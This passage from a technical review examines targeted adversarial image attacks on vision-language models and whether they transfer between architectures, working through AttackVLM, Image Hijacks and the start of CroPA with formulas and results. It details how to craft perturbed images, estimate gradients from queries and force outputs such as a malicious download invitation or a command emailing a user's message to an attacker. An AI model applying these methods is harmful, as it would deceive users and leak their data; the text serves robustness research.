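# Targeted adversarial attacks on vision-language models and their transfer across architectures

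## What a targeted attack is and what counts as a different architecture

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt, usually a question or an instruction, and answers in text. Chat assistants that describe photographs or read screenshots work this way. In a targeted adversarial attack, an attacker changes an image's pixels by amounts that people hardly notice, so that the VLM gives an answer the attacker chose. For example, the VLM might describe a bowl of fruit when given a photograph that still looks to people like a dog.

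Researchers have published such attacks on VLMs since 2023. Most of the methods need a model's weights to compute the changes, and companies don't release the weights of their commercial models. Attacking a commercial model therefore usually depends on transfer, which means that an image computed on one model also works on another. Findings on transfer conflict. A test of image jailbreaks on more than 40 models found almost no transfer, even between closely related models, while other groups report success with most of their images against commercial models of unknown design.

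### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, called embeddings. A connector, a set of trained layers, converts those vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. *SVIT* (2023), a paper on training data for VLMs, writes this path as three nested functions. In simplified notation:

answer = L( C( V(image) ), instruction )

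V is the encoder, C the connector and L the language model. L never receives pixels, so an altered image can change the answer only through the vectors that leave V. Each part is differentiable, so anyone with the weights can calculate how changing any pixel value would alter the output at any stage, such as an embedding or the probability of a particular word.

LLaVA is a simple example. Version 1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses the image encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The encoder divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches and, according to *Imp* (2024), produces 576 vectors. The connector is a small network of two fully connected layers (an MLP) that converts each vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings. All 576 vectors then enter the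 language model, Vicuna, together with the words of the question. The original LLaVA used a single linear layer instead of the MLP.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a much narrower connector, the Q-Former, which is a transformer with 188 million parameters and 32 learned query vectors that draw information from the encoder's output. With CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the encoder, the Q-Former reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. A linear layer adjusts the vectors' length, and they enter the language model ahead of the text as what *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls prefix tokens. Li and colleagues trained the queries to keep the visual information most relevant to the text, and they describe the Q-Former as an information bottleneck. It may well remove a change in the embeddings that LLaVA's MLP would pass on.

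Both teams froze the encoder's weights. LLaVA's developers trained the connector and the language model, while Li and colleagues also froze the language model and trained only the Q-Former and the linear layer. Reusing a trained encoder saves compute. It also means that many different VLMs use the same few encoders with identical weights, which matters for attacks.

### What a budget of 8/255 allows

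An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered to cause a model to make a mistake. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. An ordinary digital image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Several of the studies discussed here allow 16/255.

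*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an early account of why such small changes are enough. If a unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01 (chosen only for illustration), a budget of 8/255 raises the sum by about 47. The effect is this large because all the changes push the sum in the same direction. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, because its ups and downs cancel.

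To find the coordinated change in a deep network, most attacks use projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. For a targeted attack it goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the image through the model and compute a loss, a number that falls as the output approaches the target. Then compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction that lowers the loss.
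3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount in that direction.
4. Set any value that has strayed further than ε from the original back to the nearest allowed value (the projection), and return to step 2.

In symbols, x′ = Π( x − α·sign(∇L(x)) ), where x is the current image, x′ is the next one, α is the step size, L is now the loss and Π is the projection. Mądry and colleagues use a plus sign because they raise the loss on the correct label, whereas a targeted attack lowers the loss on the label the attacker chose. They restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images and reached nearly the same loss every time. This is good reason to think gradient descent finds about the worst image within the budget, but only for the model that supplied the gradients.

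### Surrogates, victims and access

The attacker computes the altered image using a surrogate model, then tries it on a victim model. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a victim that was not used to compute the image. An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once. Papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of altered images that produced the target output under the rule that paper uses.

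*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), the paper behind the AttackVLM method, separates the attacker's knowledge from the attacker's goal and the changes the attacker may make. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's full architecture and weights. In the strictest black-box case, the attacker sees only the text a service returns.

Many attacks on VLMs fall between the two, because the attacker has the encoder but not the rest of the model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, call this gray-box access. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) calls full access to the encoder white-box, and defends the assumption by arguing that many competitive VLMs, including Qwen-VL and Phi-Vision, are public. Under either label, a success rate is hard to interpret without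 knowing whether the victim contains the surrogate's own encoder.

### Three goals that share a name

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces the output the attacker chose, whereas any error is enough for an untargeted attack. In the VLM literature, targeted attacks have at least three quite different aims.

The loosest aim is to make the model describe chosen content. In *Breaking the weakest link*, the attacker alters a source image so that the model's description fits a target image, while the picture still looks like the source. Any wording will do, so the experimenter has to measure how closely the description matches the target. *Chain of Attack* (2024), for instance, compares the VLM's answer with the target text using CLIP's text encoders, and also reports a success rate. An attacker with this aim can work on the encoder alone.

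A second aim is to make the model output an exact string. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the target text exactly. Its usual target is the word "unknown", whatever the question. *Image Hijacks* (2023) optimises an image so that the model's word-by-word predictions match a chosen behaviour across many user inputs. Both attacks optimise the image through the encoder, connector and language model together, so the result may depend on the peculiarities of all three.

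The third aim is compliance. An image jailbreak is an image that makes a VLM carry out harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), another survey, classifies jailbreaks separately from attacks that induce false information. This makes sense because making the model describe the wrong object doesn't achieve a jailbreak. The image has to overcome the language model's training to refuse, although many different harmful answers then count as success.

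*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, hypothesizes that attacks with more specific targets transfer less well. An attack on a small image classifier picks one of ten labels, while an attack that forces a five-word transcription picks one of roughly 10²⁶ possible transcriptions. If the same holds for VLMs, attacks that aim for an exact string should transfer less well than attacks that aim for a description, and a near-zero transfer rate for one kind of target would not contradict a high rate for another.

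### What image classifiers had already shown

Research on transfer between networks predates VLMs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that many adversarial examples also misled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights, and even networks trained on a separate set of examples. These results counted errors of any kind. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues asked whether examples designed to produce a chosen label would also produce that label in other networks.

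"Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks" tested five classifiers (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It used 100 images that all five labelled correctly, each with a hand-picked target label far from the truth. Untargeted attacks computed on one network reduced the others' accuracy to 5 to 39%. Targeted attacks made the other networks give the chosen label in only 0 to 4% of cases, and targeted transfer between the three ResNets was hardly better.

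Their geometric analysis partly explains this. Around the one photograph they examined closely, the region that a network labels correctly had a similar shape in all five networks, so a change that moves the image out of that region in one network tends to do so in the others. Farther away, the labels differed between networks, and the networks' gradients were nearly orthogonal to each other. Following one network's gradient towards "sea lion" is therefore a poor way to find an image that another network labels "sea lion".

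Computing the image on an ensemble of networks improved targeted transfer considerably. When Liu and colleagues used four networks and tested the image on a fifth, the fifth gave the chosen label in 38 to 46% of cases if it was a ResNet, 24% if it was VGG-16 and 11% if it was GoogLeNet. The ResNet figures are probably higher partly because the ensemble still contained two other ResNets. They also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial labelling service of unknown design. They judged subjectively that 18% of the ensemble's targeted images received labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those computed on VGG-16 alone.

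The images in these experiments were altered much more visibly than those in recent work. The root-mean-square change was about 23 on a 0–255 scale for single networks and about 30 for targeted ensembles, whereas a budget of 8/255 caps it at 8.

Later work was less pessimistic about single surrogates. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) found that earlier attempts had stopped optimising too soon. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, DenseNet-121 assigned the chosen label to 72.5% of the images made using one ResNet-50, but Inception-v3 did so for only 9.4%. The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks has narrowed but remains. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still lists difficulties specific to targeted transfer, and *Chain of Attack* found that large VLMs are much easier to push into an unrelated answer than into a chosen one.

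### Degrees of architectural difference

The surrogate and method were the same, so the difference between 72.5% and 9.4% came from the victim alone. For a VLM, "a different architecture" can mean a change in any of the three parts, and papers do not always distinguish between them. The examples below come mostly from the table of thirteen representative VLMs in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

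| Difference between surrogate and victim | Example | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoder weights | LLaVA-1.5 with a Vicuna of 7 or of 13 billion parameters | The same pixels give the same embeddings |
| Same encoder family | CLIP ViT-L in LLaVA, EVA-CLIP ViT-g in BLIP-2 | Embeddings differ; both encoders learned from images with captions |
| Encoder trained with another objective | A classifier trained on labels, CLIP trained on captions | Training rewarded different features |
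| Another connector or language model | BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which share an encoder | The same embeddings meet different later layers |
| No separate encoder | A VLM whose language model takes in image patches almost directly | No embedding to aim at before the language model |
| Design unknown | A commercial VLM | Unknown |

Two models can differ in several of these respects at once, as LLaVA and BLIP-2 do, so the rows are not successive levels. The language model and connector share a row because changing the language model usually means training a new connector. All thirteen VLMs in the survey have an encoder.

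Component names are a poor guide to how much two architectures differ. The survey lists "CLIP ViT-L" for both LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, although Liu and colleagues switched to the 336-pixel version of that encoder for LLaVA-1.5. It also lists a linear connector for MiniGPT-4, whereas the LLaVA-1.5 paper classes MiniGPT-4 with models that use a resampler such as the Q-Former.

Classifier experiments give some idea of how much a change of encoder can reduce transfer. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon computed targeted images on an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The images produced the chosen label in 40.0% of cases on VGG-16, also convolutional, in 3.9% on ViT, a transformer trained as a classifier, and in 0.4% on CLIP, here a transformer trained on captions. Most of the drop comes with the move from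 convolutions to a transformer. The further drop on CLIP may reflect its training objective, although CLIP was also trained on different data.

But the gap also depended on the surrogate. When Springer and colleagues replaced it with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand very small perturbations, the three rates rose to 78.8%, 33.4% and 11.2%. They infer that such a network relies on features that many other networks also use. A failed transfer between two encoders may therefore reflect the choice of surrogate as much as the difference between their architectures.

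A commercial victim model might use the surrogate's own encoder, a close relative of it, or no encoder at all, so a successful attack shows that the image transferred, but not which architectural difference it transferred across.

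## Matching a target text or a reference image: AttackVLM

AttackVLM alters an image to make the victim model describe content that the attacker specifies in a sentence. Yunqing Zhao, Tianyu Pang and colleagues presented the method in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. In one demonstration, the original picture shows an armchair shaped like an avocado, and the target text is "A hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911". BLIP-2 captions the altered picture as a pencil drawing of a small sports car.

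The method has two stages. First, the attacker computes an adversarial image on a surrogate encoder, without contacting the victim. Then the attacker sends variants of that image to the victim and uses the answers to improve the image. Only the first stage tests transfer, because the second relies on the victim's answers. The paper's best scores come from running both stages.

### Two ways to define the target

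CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, and an image and its caption get similar embeddings. An attacker who wants an image to "mean" a sentence can therefore push the image's embedding towards the sentence's embedding. Zhao, Pang and colleagues call this matching image-text features, or MF-it. With f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder, t for the target text and x′ for the altered image, the attacker solves

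maximise f(x′) · g(t), keeping every pixel value within ε of the original.

Both embeddings have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way.

The alternative, matching image-image features or MF-ii, first turns the sentence into a picture. A text-to-image model h draws a reference image h(t), and the attacker pushes the altered image's embedding towards the embedding of that drawing:

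maximise f(x′) · f(h(t)), under the same limit.

The attacker needs gradients only from f, so the text-to-image model can be a commercial service that only returns images. The team used Stable Diffusion for the measured experiments and added Midjourney and DALL-E for demonstrations. Their target sentences were captions from a collection that pairs each one with a real photograph, but they generated reference images because a real attacker might want a sentence with no existing image. They report that real and generated references worked about equally well.

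Earlier research found that models trained to match images with text may treat a caption as a bag of words, largely ignoring how the words fit together. Such a model can't reliably measure whether an image shows what a sentence describes. The argument for matching a reference image instead of the target text is that comparing two images avoids relying on that measure.

Both versions use the projected gradient descent described earlier, with 100 steps that each change a pixel value by 1 and a cap of 8 on the total change. Processing one image takes less than a second on a single data-centre GPU. The resulting perturbation does not look like the target. When the team amplified one tenfold, a model captioned it as an abstract pattern in black and green.

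### Refining the image with the victim's answers

The second stage, matching text-text features or MF-tt, compares the victim's answer with the target sentence directly. If p(x′) is the answer that the victim gives to the altered image, the score to maximise is

s(x′) = g( p(x′) ) · g(t).

This is much closer to what the attacker wants, since it concerns the answer itself. But the attacker can't compute its gradient without the victim's weights, so Zhao, Pang and colleagues estimate the gradient with a random gradient-free method:

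1. Add random noise to the current image to make N noisy copies, and send each copy to the victim along with the usual question.
2. Embed each answer with the text encoder and measure how much closer to the target it is than the answer to the image without the noise.
3. Average the N noise patterns, weighting each by the improvement it produced. A pattern that made the answer worse gets a negative weight.

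The estimate is (1/Nσ) · Σ [ s(x′ + σδₙ) − s(x′) ] · δₙ, where δₙ is the n-th noise pattern and σ sets its size. The attacker then moves every pixel value one step in the estimated direction and clips the result to stay within the budget.

The attack used 100 noisy copies per step for eight steps, or about 800 queries to the victim model per image. The gradient estimate is still crude, because 100 random patterns cover only a tiny part of a space of more than 150,000 pixel values. The formula also gives the true gradient only as the noise shrinks towards zero and the number of copies grows without limit, but the noise here had a standard deviation of 8, as large as the whole perturbation budget. The starting point therefore matters, and the attack starts from the image that MF-ii produced.

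### Six victims and one score

The original images came from the ImageNet validation set. For each image, the team picked a random target caption from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, so the target was unrelated to the picture. A typical target is "Two giraffes standing near each other in the zoo." The perturbation budget was 8/255. Every victim model was asked the same question, "what is the content of this image?"

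The six victim models have quite different designs. LLaVA, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 each combine an encoder, a connector and a language model. MiniGPT-4 is a chat model that uses the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, is much smaller, with 224 million parameters. UniDiffuser is a diffusion model that can caption an image or generate one from a caption. Img2Prompt is an add-on module that prepares prompts about an image so that an ordinary language model can answer questions about it.

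The team scored each attack by CLIP similarity, the cosine between a CLIP text encoder's embeddings of the victim's answer and the target caption. They computed this score with the text encoders of five CLIP models and called the average the ensemble score. They don't report an attack success rate, although they claim "a surprisingly high success rate" in the abstract.

### What transferred

The raw scores are misleading because unrelated sentences don't score zero. LLaVA's description of an unaltered photograph has a similarity of 0.388 to a randomly chosen caption, and MF-ii raises this to 0.400. The table below therefore gives the difference between the two scores for all six victim models, calculated from the ensemble scores of Zhao, Pang and colleagues. The last column gives the further gain when the query stage follows MF-ii.

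| Victim | Parameters | Score on clean images | Gain from MF-it | Gain from MF-ii | Further gain from queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 224 million | 0.450 | +0.033 | +0.305 | +0.091 |
| UniDiffuser | 1.4 billion | 0.402 | +0.254 | +0.298 | +0.043 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.1 billion | 0.417 | +0.026 | +0.105 | +0.092 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.7 billion | 0.452 | +0.031 | +0.091 | +0.095 |
| Img2Prompt | 1.7 billion | 0.461 | +0.009 | +0.015 | +0.315 |
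| LLaVA | 13.3 billion | 0.388 | +0.009 | +0.012 | +0.142 |

According to the paper's introduction, the transfer attacks alone induce targeted responses with a high success rate. The MF-ii column supports this for BLIP and UniDiffuser. Scores for MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 rose about a third as much. Scores for Img2Prompt and LLaVA barely changed, and because the paper gives no error margins for these scores, a gain of 0.012 may not differ from zero. With one of the five text encoders, LLaVA's gain was 0.004.

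The size of the victim model doesn't explain this pattern. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA both have about 14 billion parameters and a Vicuna language model, yet MF-ii moved MiniGPT-4 almost nine times as far. Img2Prompt barely moved, though it is close to UniDiffuser in size.

The demonstrations look considerably better than the average results. In one conversation, LLaVA receives a photograph of a cat playing with toilet paper, altered with an astronaut on a horse as the target, and describes a person in a space suit and a horse. The paper doesn't say which stage of the attack produced that image, but given the averages, queries to LLaVA probably contributed a lot.

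In the published scores, the MF-it rows for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimal places under all five text encoders, although the two models' scores on clean images differ under every encoder. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one row is probably a copying error, and the MF-it gain for either BLIP or BLIP-2 is unreliable. The MF-ii rows differ, so the problem does not change the main pattern.

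### Did the victims contain the surrogate's encoder?

We could learn a good deal from these gains about how architecture affects transfer if we knew which surrogate was used for each victim. The paper doesn't list these pairings and names surrogates only as examples. Its algorithm takes "a ViT-B/32 or ViT-L/14 visual encoder of CLIP", and its abstract mentions "CLIP and BLIP". The pairings therefore have to be inferred from indirect evidence.

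The evidence is best for UniDiffuser. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024), which describes a later attack tested on many of the same victims, states that UniDiffuser uses CLIP's ViT-B/32 as its visual encoder. It therefore labels attacks computed on that encoder gray-box. ViT-B/32 is also the example in AttackVLM's diagram of its method, and one of only two CLIP models in its tests on surrogates.

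*MirrorCheck* (2024), a defence, uses a text-to-image model to generate an image from the victim model's answer, then compares it with the submitted image using several CLIP image encoders. After a successful attack, the similarity drops because the generated image shows the target while the submitted image still shows the original scene. The similarity should not drop under the surrogate's own encoder, because the attacker has moved the altered image's embedding close to the target in that encoder's embedding space.

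For UniDiffuser, one encoder behaves this way. Under ViT-B/32, the similarity is 0.764 on clean images and 0.765 after AttackVLM's transfer attack, whereas under CLIP's ResNet-50 it falls from 0.737 to 0.408. This is quite strong evidence that ViT-B/32 was the surrogate in that experiment, and it was probably the surrogate in the original experiment too. If so, the gain of 0.298 on UniDiffuser comes from attacking a victim model through its own encoder, and is little evidence of whether the attack transfers between encoders.

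BLIP's gain may have a similar explanation. The attack may have been computed on BLIP itself, which would hardly make it a transfer attack. The paper's abstract lists BLIP as a surrogate but not as a victim, although the table of victims includes it. The *MirrorCheck* scores also fit this explanation, because BLIP's similarity drops when measured with any of the five CLIP encoders, which is hard to explain if one of them was the surrogate and the attack worked. Still, nothing in the paper settles whether BLIP was attacked this way.

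Any CLIP surrogate from OpenAI would have been a different network from the encoder in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), which tests attacks on CLIP and on VLMs built from it, lists EVA-CLIP's ViT-G/14 as the encoder of both BLIP-2 and MiniGPT4-v2, a later version of MiniGPT-4. A shared encoder would also explain why the two victims' gains are close, at 0.091 and 0.105. The moderate transfer may therefore be real transfer between encoders. It may also come from a BLIP surrogate, because *MirrorCheck* again finds no CLIP encoder that stands out.

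The result on LLaVA is puzzling. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA's encoder is CLIP's ViT-L/14, one of the two encoders that AttackVLM's algorithm names as a possible surrogate. If the surrogate was ViT-B/32, the attack failed to transfer between two encoders that OpenAI trained on the same data with the same objective, yet did better on victims whose encoder came from another group. If the surrogate was ViT-L/14, the attack failed on a victim that contained the surrogate itself.

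The second possibility is plausible because AttackVLM matches a single embedding that summarises the whole image, while LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors, 256 of them for a 224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches. An attacker can change the summary a lot while leaving many patch vectors close to where they were. So even when the victim shares the encoder that was attacked, the attack also has to change the vectors that the victim uses.

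### Why matching the text directly transfers worse

Before trying any victim, the team measured how well the altered images fitted the target text according to the surrogate itself. This used the similarity between an image embedding and a text embedding, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in the table above. On CLIP ViT-B/32 the averages were as follows:

| Image | Similarity to the target text |
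|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 0.142 |
| Stable Diffusion's drawing of the target | 0.313 |
| Photograph altered with MF-ii | 0.302 |
| Photograph altered with MF-it | 0.570 |

MF-it does much better than MF-ii on all five surrogates tested, as expected, because it directly maximises the similarity being measured here. But MF-ii has the larger gain on all six victims. Zhao, Pang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that MF-it exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share.

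That is plausible given the drawing's score. Stable Diffusion drew the picture to fit the caption, yet it reaches only 0.313. By the surrogate's measure, an altered photograph that scores 0.570 fits the caption far better than an actual picture of the scene. MF-it has thus moved the photograph's embedding to where pictures of giraffes don't normally lie. There is no particular reason to expect another encoder to treat such an image as giraffes, and a victim's later layers were trained on the embeddings of ordinary pictures.

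MF-ii can't easily overshoot in this way, because its target is the embedding of a picture. It reaches 0.302, which is 94% of the way from the unaltered photograph to the drawing. By this surrogate's measure, the altered photograph shows the target about as well as the drawing does. The attack therefore worked on the surrogate but didn't transfer to LLaVA, and poor optimisation is unlikely to be the reason.

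The results on UniDiffuser give the overfitting explanation some independent support. If MF-it does poorly because it depends on the surrogate's quirks, it should do much better on a victim that has the same quirks. MF-it achieves 85% of MF-ii's gain on UniDiffuser, which probably contains the surrogate, but only a quarter of MF-ii's gain on MiniGPT-4.

This explanation was offered after the fact, and the team didn't test it directly. They could, for instance, have stopped MF-it once the image fitted the text as well as the drawing did, then checked whether transfer improved. MF-ii's performance also depends on the reference image, as Zhao, Pang and colleagues mention in their conference slides. If Stable Diffusion draws one giraffe where the caption has two, the attack aims at one giraffe. And since MF-ii compares whole images, it gives no special weight to the part of the reference that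 matters. Later attacks address this weakness by comparing crops.

### How much the queries added

On Img2Prompt and LLaVA, nearly all of the combined attack's success comes from the queries. Transfer contributes only 0.015 of the 0.330 rise in Img2Prompt's score and 0.012 of the 0.154 rise in LLaVA's. The results for these two victims show that an attacker who can ask a model several hundred questions about each image can push its answers towards a target. A reader who saw only the paper's best row for each victim would wrongly conclude that images computed on an encoder work reasonably well on all six models.

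This matters for commercial services, where the second stage is expensive and a provider could notice or limit it. It requires about 800 requests per image, nearly all with noisy copies of the same picture, while a transfer attack needs one. The paper also reports that the tests on surrogates took 126 GPU hours and the tests on victims 2,448, although the latter figure includes running much larger models.

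The team tested on UniDiffuser whether the queries needed to start from MF-ii's image. They kept the total budget at 8, varied the split from all 8 for transfer to all 8 for queries, and found that a combination worked best. But transfer alone already works well on UniDiffuser, so this result doesn't settle the question for LLaVA. MF-ii may have partly transferred to LLaVA, shifting its internal vectors some of the way to the target without changing the answer, and the queries then did the rest. Or MF-ii may not have transferred at all, in which case queries starting from the clean photograph would have done as well. Running the same test on LLaVA would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

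The query stage also increases the similarity between answer and target as measured by a CLIP text encoder, and the evaluation uses CLIP text encoders too. High scores might therefore partly reflect wording that CLIP happens to rate as similar. The gains on Img2Prompt are large under all five text encoders, between 0.299 and 0.367, so the attack didn't just exploit one of them. But all five come from OpenAI's CLIP models and may share flaws. The transfer stage doesn't have this problem, since it never uses the victim's answers.

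### What CLIP similarity leaves open

Even with the baseline subtracted, an average similarity doesn't show how often the attack succeeded. If a fully successful answer scores about 0.85, roughly the best average in the paper, MiniGPT-4's gain of 0.105 could mean that a quarter of the images succeeded completely and the rest had no effect. It could equally mean that every answer moved slightly closer to the target but none described it.

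The paper shows this drift in two failures on LLaVA, which the team describes as lying somewhere between the original content and the target. In one, the original is an illustration of a goldfish and the target is a black and white terrier. LLaVA answers that the image shows a small white and black fish, which combines the target's colours with the original animal. The matching colours may well raise the answer's similarity score under a CLIP text encoder, though anyone checking for a terrier would call it a failure. The team says that more optimisation steps could effectively fix such cases, but gives no numbers.

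Similar mixtures appear when the team adds random noise to a finished adversarial image. In one example, a pencil drawing of a sports car has been altered to resemble a hamburger to the model, and the caption at first describes only a hamburger. With more noise, the caption describes a drawing of a burger and a car on a piece of paper, and with still more, it describes the sports car again.

*Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples* makes it possible to check the measure, because it reports both CLIP similarity and a success rate under its own criterion. For one attack, called AdvDiffuser and computed on four CLIP encoders, the paper gives these pairs:

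| Victim | CLIP similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.677 | 86.7% |
| LLaVA | 0.551 | 25.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.540 | 8.6% |

Large differences in similarity correspond to large differences in success, but LLaVA and BLIP-2 are only 0.011 apart in similarity, and the attack succeeds three times as often on LLaVA. This may be partly because the victims start from different baselines. In AttackVLM's experiments, LLaVA's answers to clean images scored 0.064 lower than BLIP-2's, so the same final score represents a bigger change for LLaVA. Answer length may matter too. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 often reply with a paragraph, and a paragraph that includes the target scene among many other details will probably be less similar to a one-line caption than BLIP-2's short answers are.

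In AttackVLM's experiments, MF-ii raised BLIP-2's similarity score to 0.543, almost the same as the score that went with a success rate of 8.6% here. This suggests that a gain of 0.091 on BLIP-2 could mean that fewer than one image in ten produced the target description. The comparison is rough, because the two papers may differ in their targets and in how they compute the score.

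## Forcing an exact output: Image Hijacks and cross-prompt attacks

AttackVLM's transfer stage moves a photograph's embedding towards that of a chosen picture or caption, but it doesn't control the exact wording of the victim model's answer. An attacker who wants a particular sentence, such as an invitation to download a file from a malicious website, needs a loss on the output text. This requires gradients through the whole VLM, because the language model generates the text.

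### A loss on the answer

Suppose the target string consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a question q, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

−Σᵢ log P( tᵢ | x′, q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁ ).

P is the probability the VLM assigns to each target token given the earlier target tokens. Supplying those earlier tokens, called teacher forcing, gives the attacker a useful gradient even when the model would still generate a very different answer.

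With this loss, any embedding works if it makes this particular connector and language model output the string, whereas embedding matching specifies a target embedding. Nothing keeps the embedding close to those of real pictures, which is probably also why AttackVLM's text-matching variant transferred badly. We should therefore expect worse transfer than from an attack that imitates a reference image.

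Luke Bailey, Euan Ong and colleagues put this loss in a more general form in *Image Hijacks*, under the name behaviour matching:

minimise Σ CE( M(x′, q), B(q) ), summed over a training set of questions q.

M is the whole VLM with teacher forcing, B(q) is the output the attacker wants for question q, and CE is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed string is the sum above. B(q) can vary with q. In one of the team's attacks, the model has to repeat the user's message inside a command that would email that message to the attacker.

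The target output B(q) can also be a set of probabilities instead of text. Image Hijacks aims to make LLaVA answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. It records the probabilities LLaVA produces when a written instruction to that effect precedes the question, then trains an image that makes LLaVA reproduce them without the instruction. Training on the text of the answers alone would have given a weak signal, because a question about the capital of the United States gets the same answer with or without the instruction.

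Bailey and colleagues had first tried to bring an image's embedding close to that of the written instruction, but couldn't get close enough to affect the model. Images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space, a separation known as the modality gap. Their alternative worked fairly well when pixel changes were unlimited, with 85% of answers to 20 test questions consistent with the move to Rome. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, only 10% were.

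### Success across questions

To force the fixed string, Bailey and colleagues attacked a LLaVA model built on CLIP's ViT-L/14 and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. The target was a nine-word sentence inviting the user to download a guide from a suspicious website. They trained the attack on instructions from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, and tested it on 1,000 held-out instructions. They counted an answer as a success only if it matched the target exactly, apart from spaces at either end.

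| Perturbation budget | Exact string | User's message repeated in an email command |
|---|---|---|
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of instructions, not of images. At 32/255, an altered image produced the sentence for 100% of the held-out instructions. Even at 4/255, half the budget AttackVLM used, the attack nearly always worked. The email command is harder because the model must copy the user's words into an otherwise fixed template, and one wrong character can break the command.

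### The same attack on another model

Image Hijacks then tested transfer between LLaVA and a version of BLIP-2 whose language model is Flan-T5-XL. Images computed on either model had a 0% success rate on the other. The two models differ in encoder, connector and language model, so this result can't show which difference stopped the attack.

In a second, more informative test, Bailey and colleagues trained one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together by adding the two models' losses, then tried it on the same BLIP-2, which they had not used in training.

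| Model | Role | Exact string |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B | Surrogate | 99.8% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | Surrogate | 80.6% |
| BLIP-2 Flan-T5-XL | Victim | 0% |

InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 share an encoder, so BLIP-2's connector received the same embeddings that made InstructBLIP produce the sentence four times out of five. The failure on BLIP-2 must therefore arise after the encoder, in the Q-Former or the language model. The test conditions also favored the attack, since the objective as written sets no limit on the pixel changes, and the team reported the training run, out of several, with the lowest final loss on BLIP-2 itself.

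That loss did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, which Bailey and colleagues take as a sign that a larger ensemble might transfer. If the loss is an average per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 5 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.7% for each target token, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. The target sentence has nine words, and therefore at least nine tokens, so at 5% per token its probability would be around two in a trillion. The image changed BLIP-2's predictions but left them very far from the target.

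It is also unclear whether the change was specific to the target sentence. An image that merely disturbs BLIP-2's usual description could make many unrelated sentences somewhat more likely. Measuring the loss on a sentence the image was not trained to produce would test this.

Bailey and colleagues note that earlier transferable attacks on VLMs, including AttackVLM, change what the model perceives in the image, while their own attack hides an instruction in it. They doubt that the methods that made the earlier attacks transfer would work for theirs without changes.

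### CroPA: training against hostile prompts

Bailey and colleagues obtained transfer across questions by training on a very large set of them. Luo and colleagues wanted the same result from only a few prompts, and their Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA) makes each prompt work against the image during training. In their notation, simplified,

min over δᵥ, max over δₜ, of loss( f(image + δᵥ, prompt + δₜ), T ).

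Here f is the VLM, T is the target text, δᵥ is the change to the pixels and δₜ is a change to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. The training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the set and compute the loss for the target text.
2. Change the pixels slightly so that the loss falls, and clip the total change to the perturbation budget.
3. At longer intervals, change the prompt's embeddings so that the loss rises.

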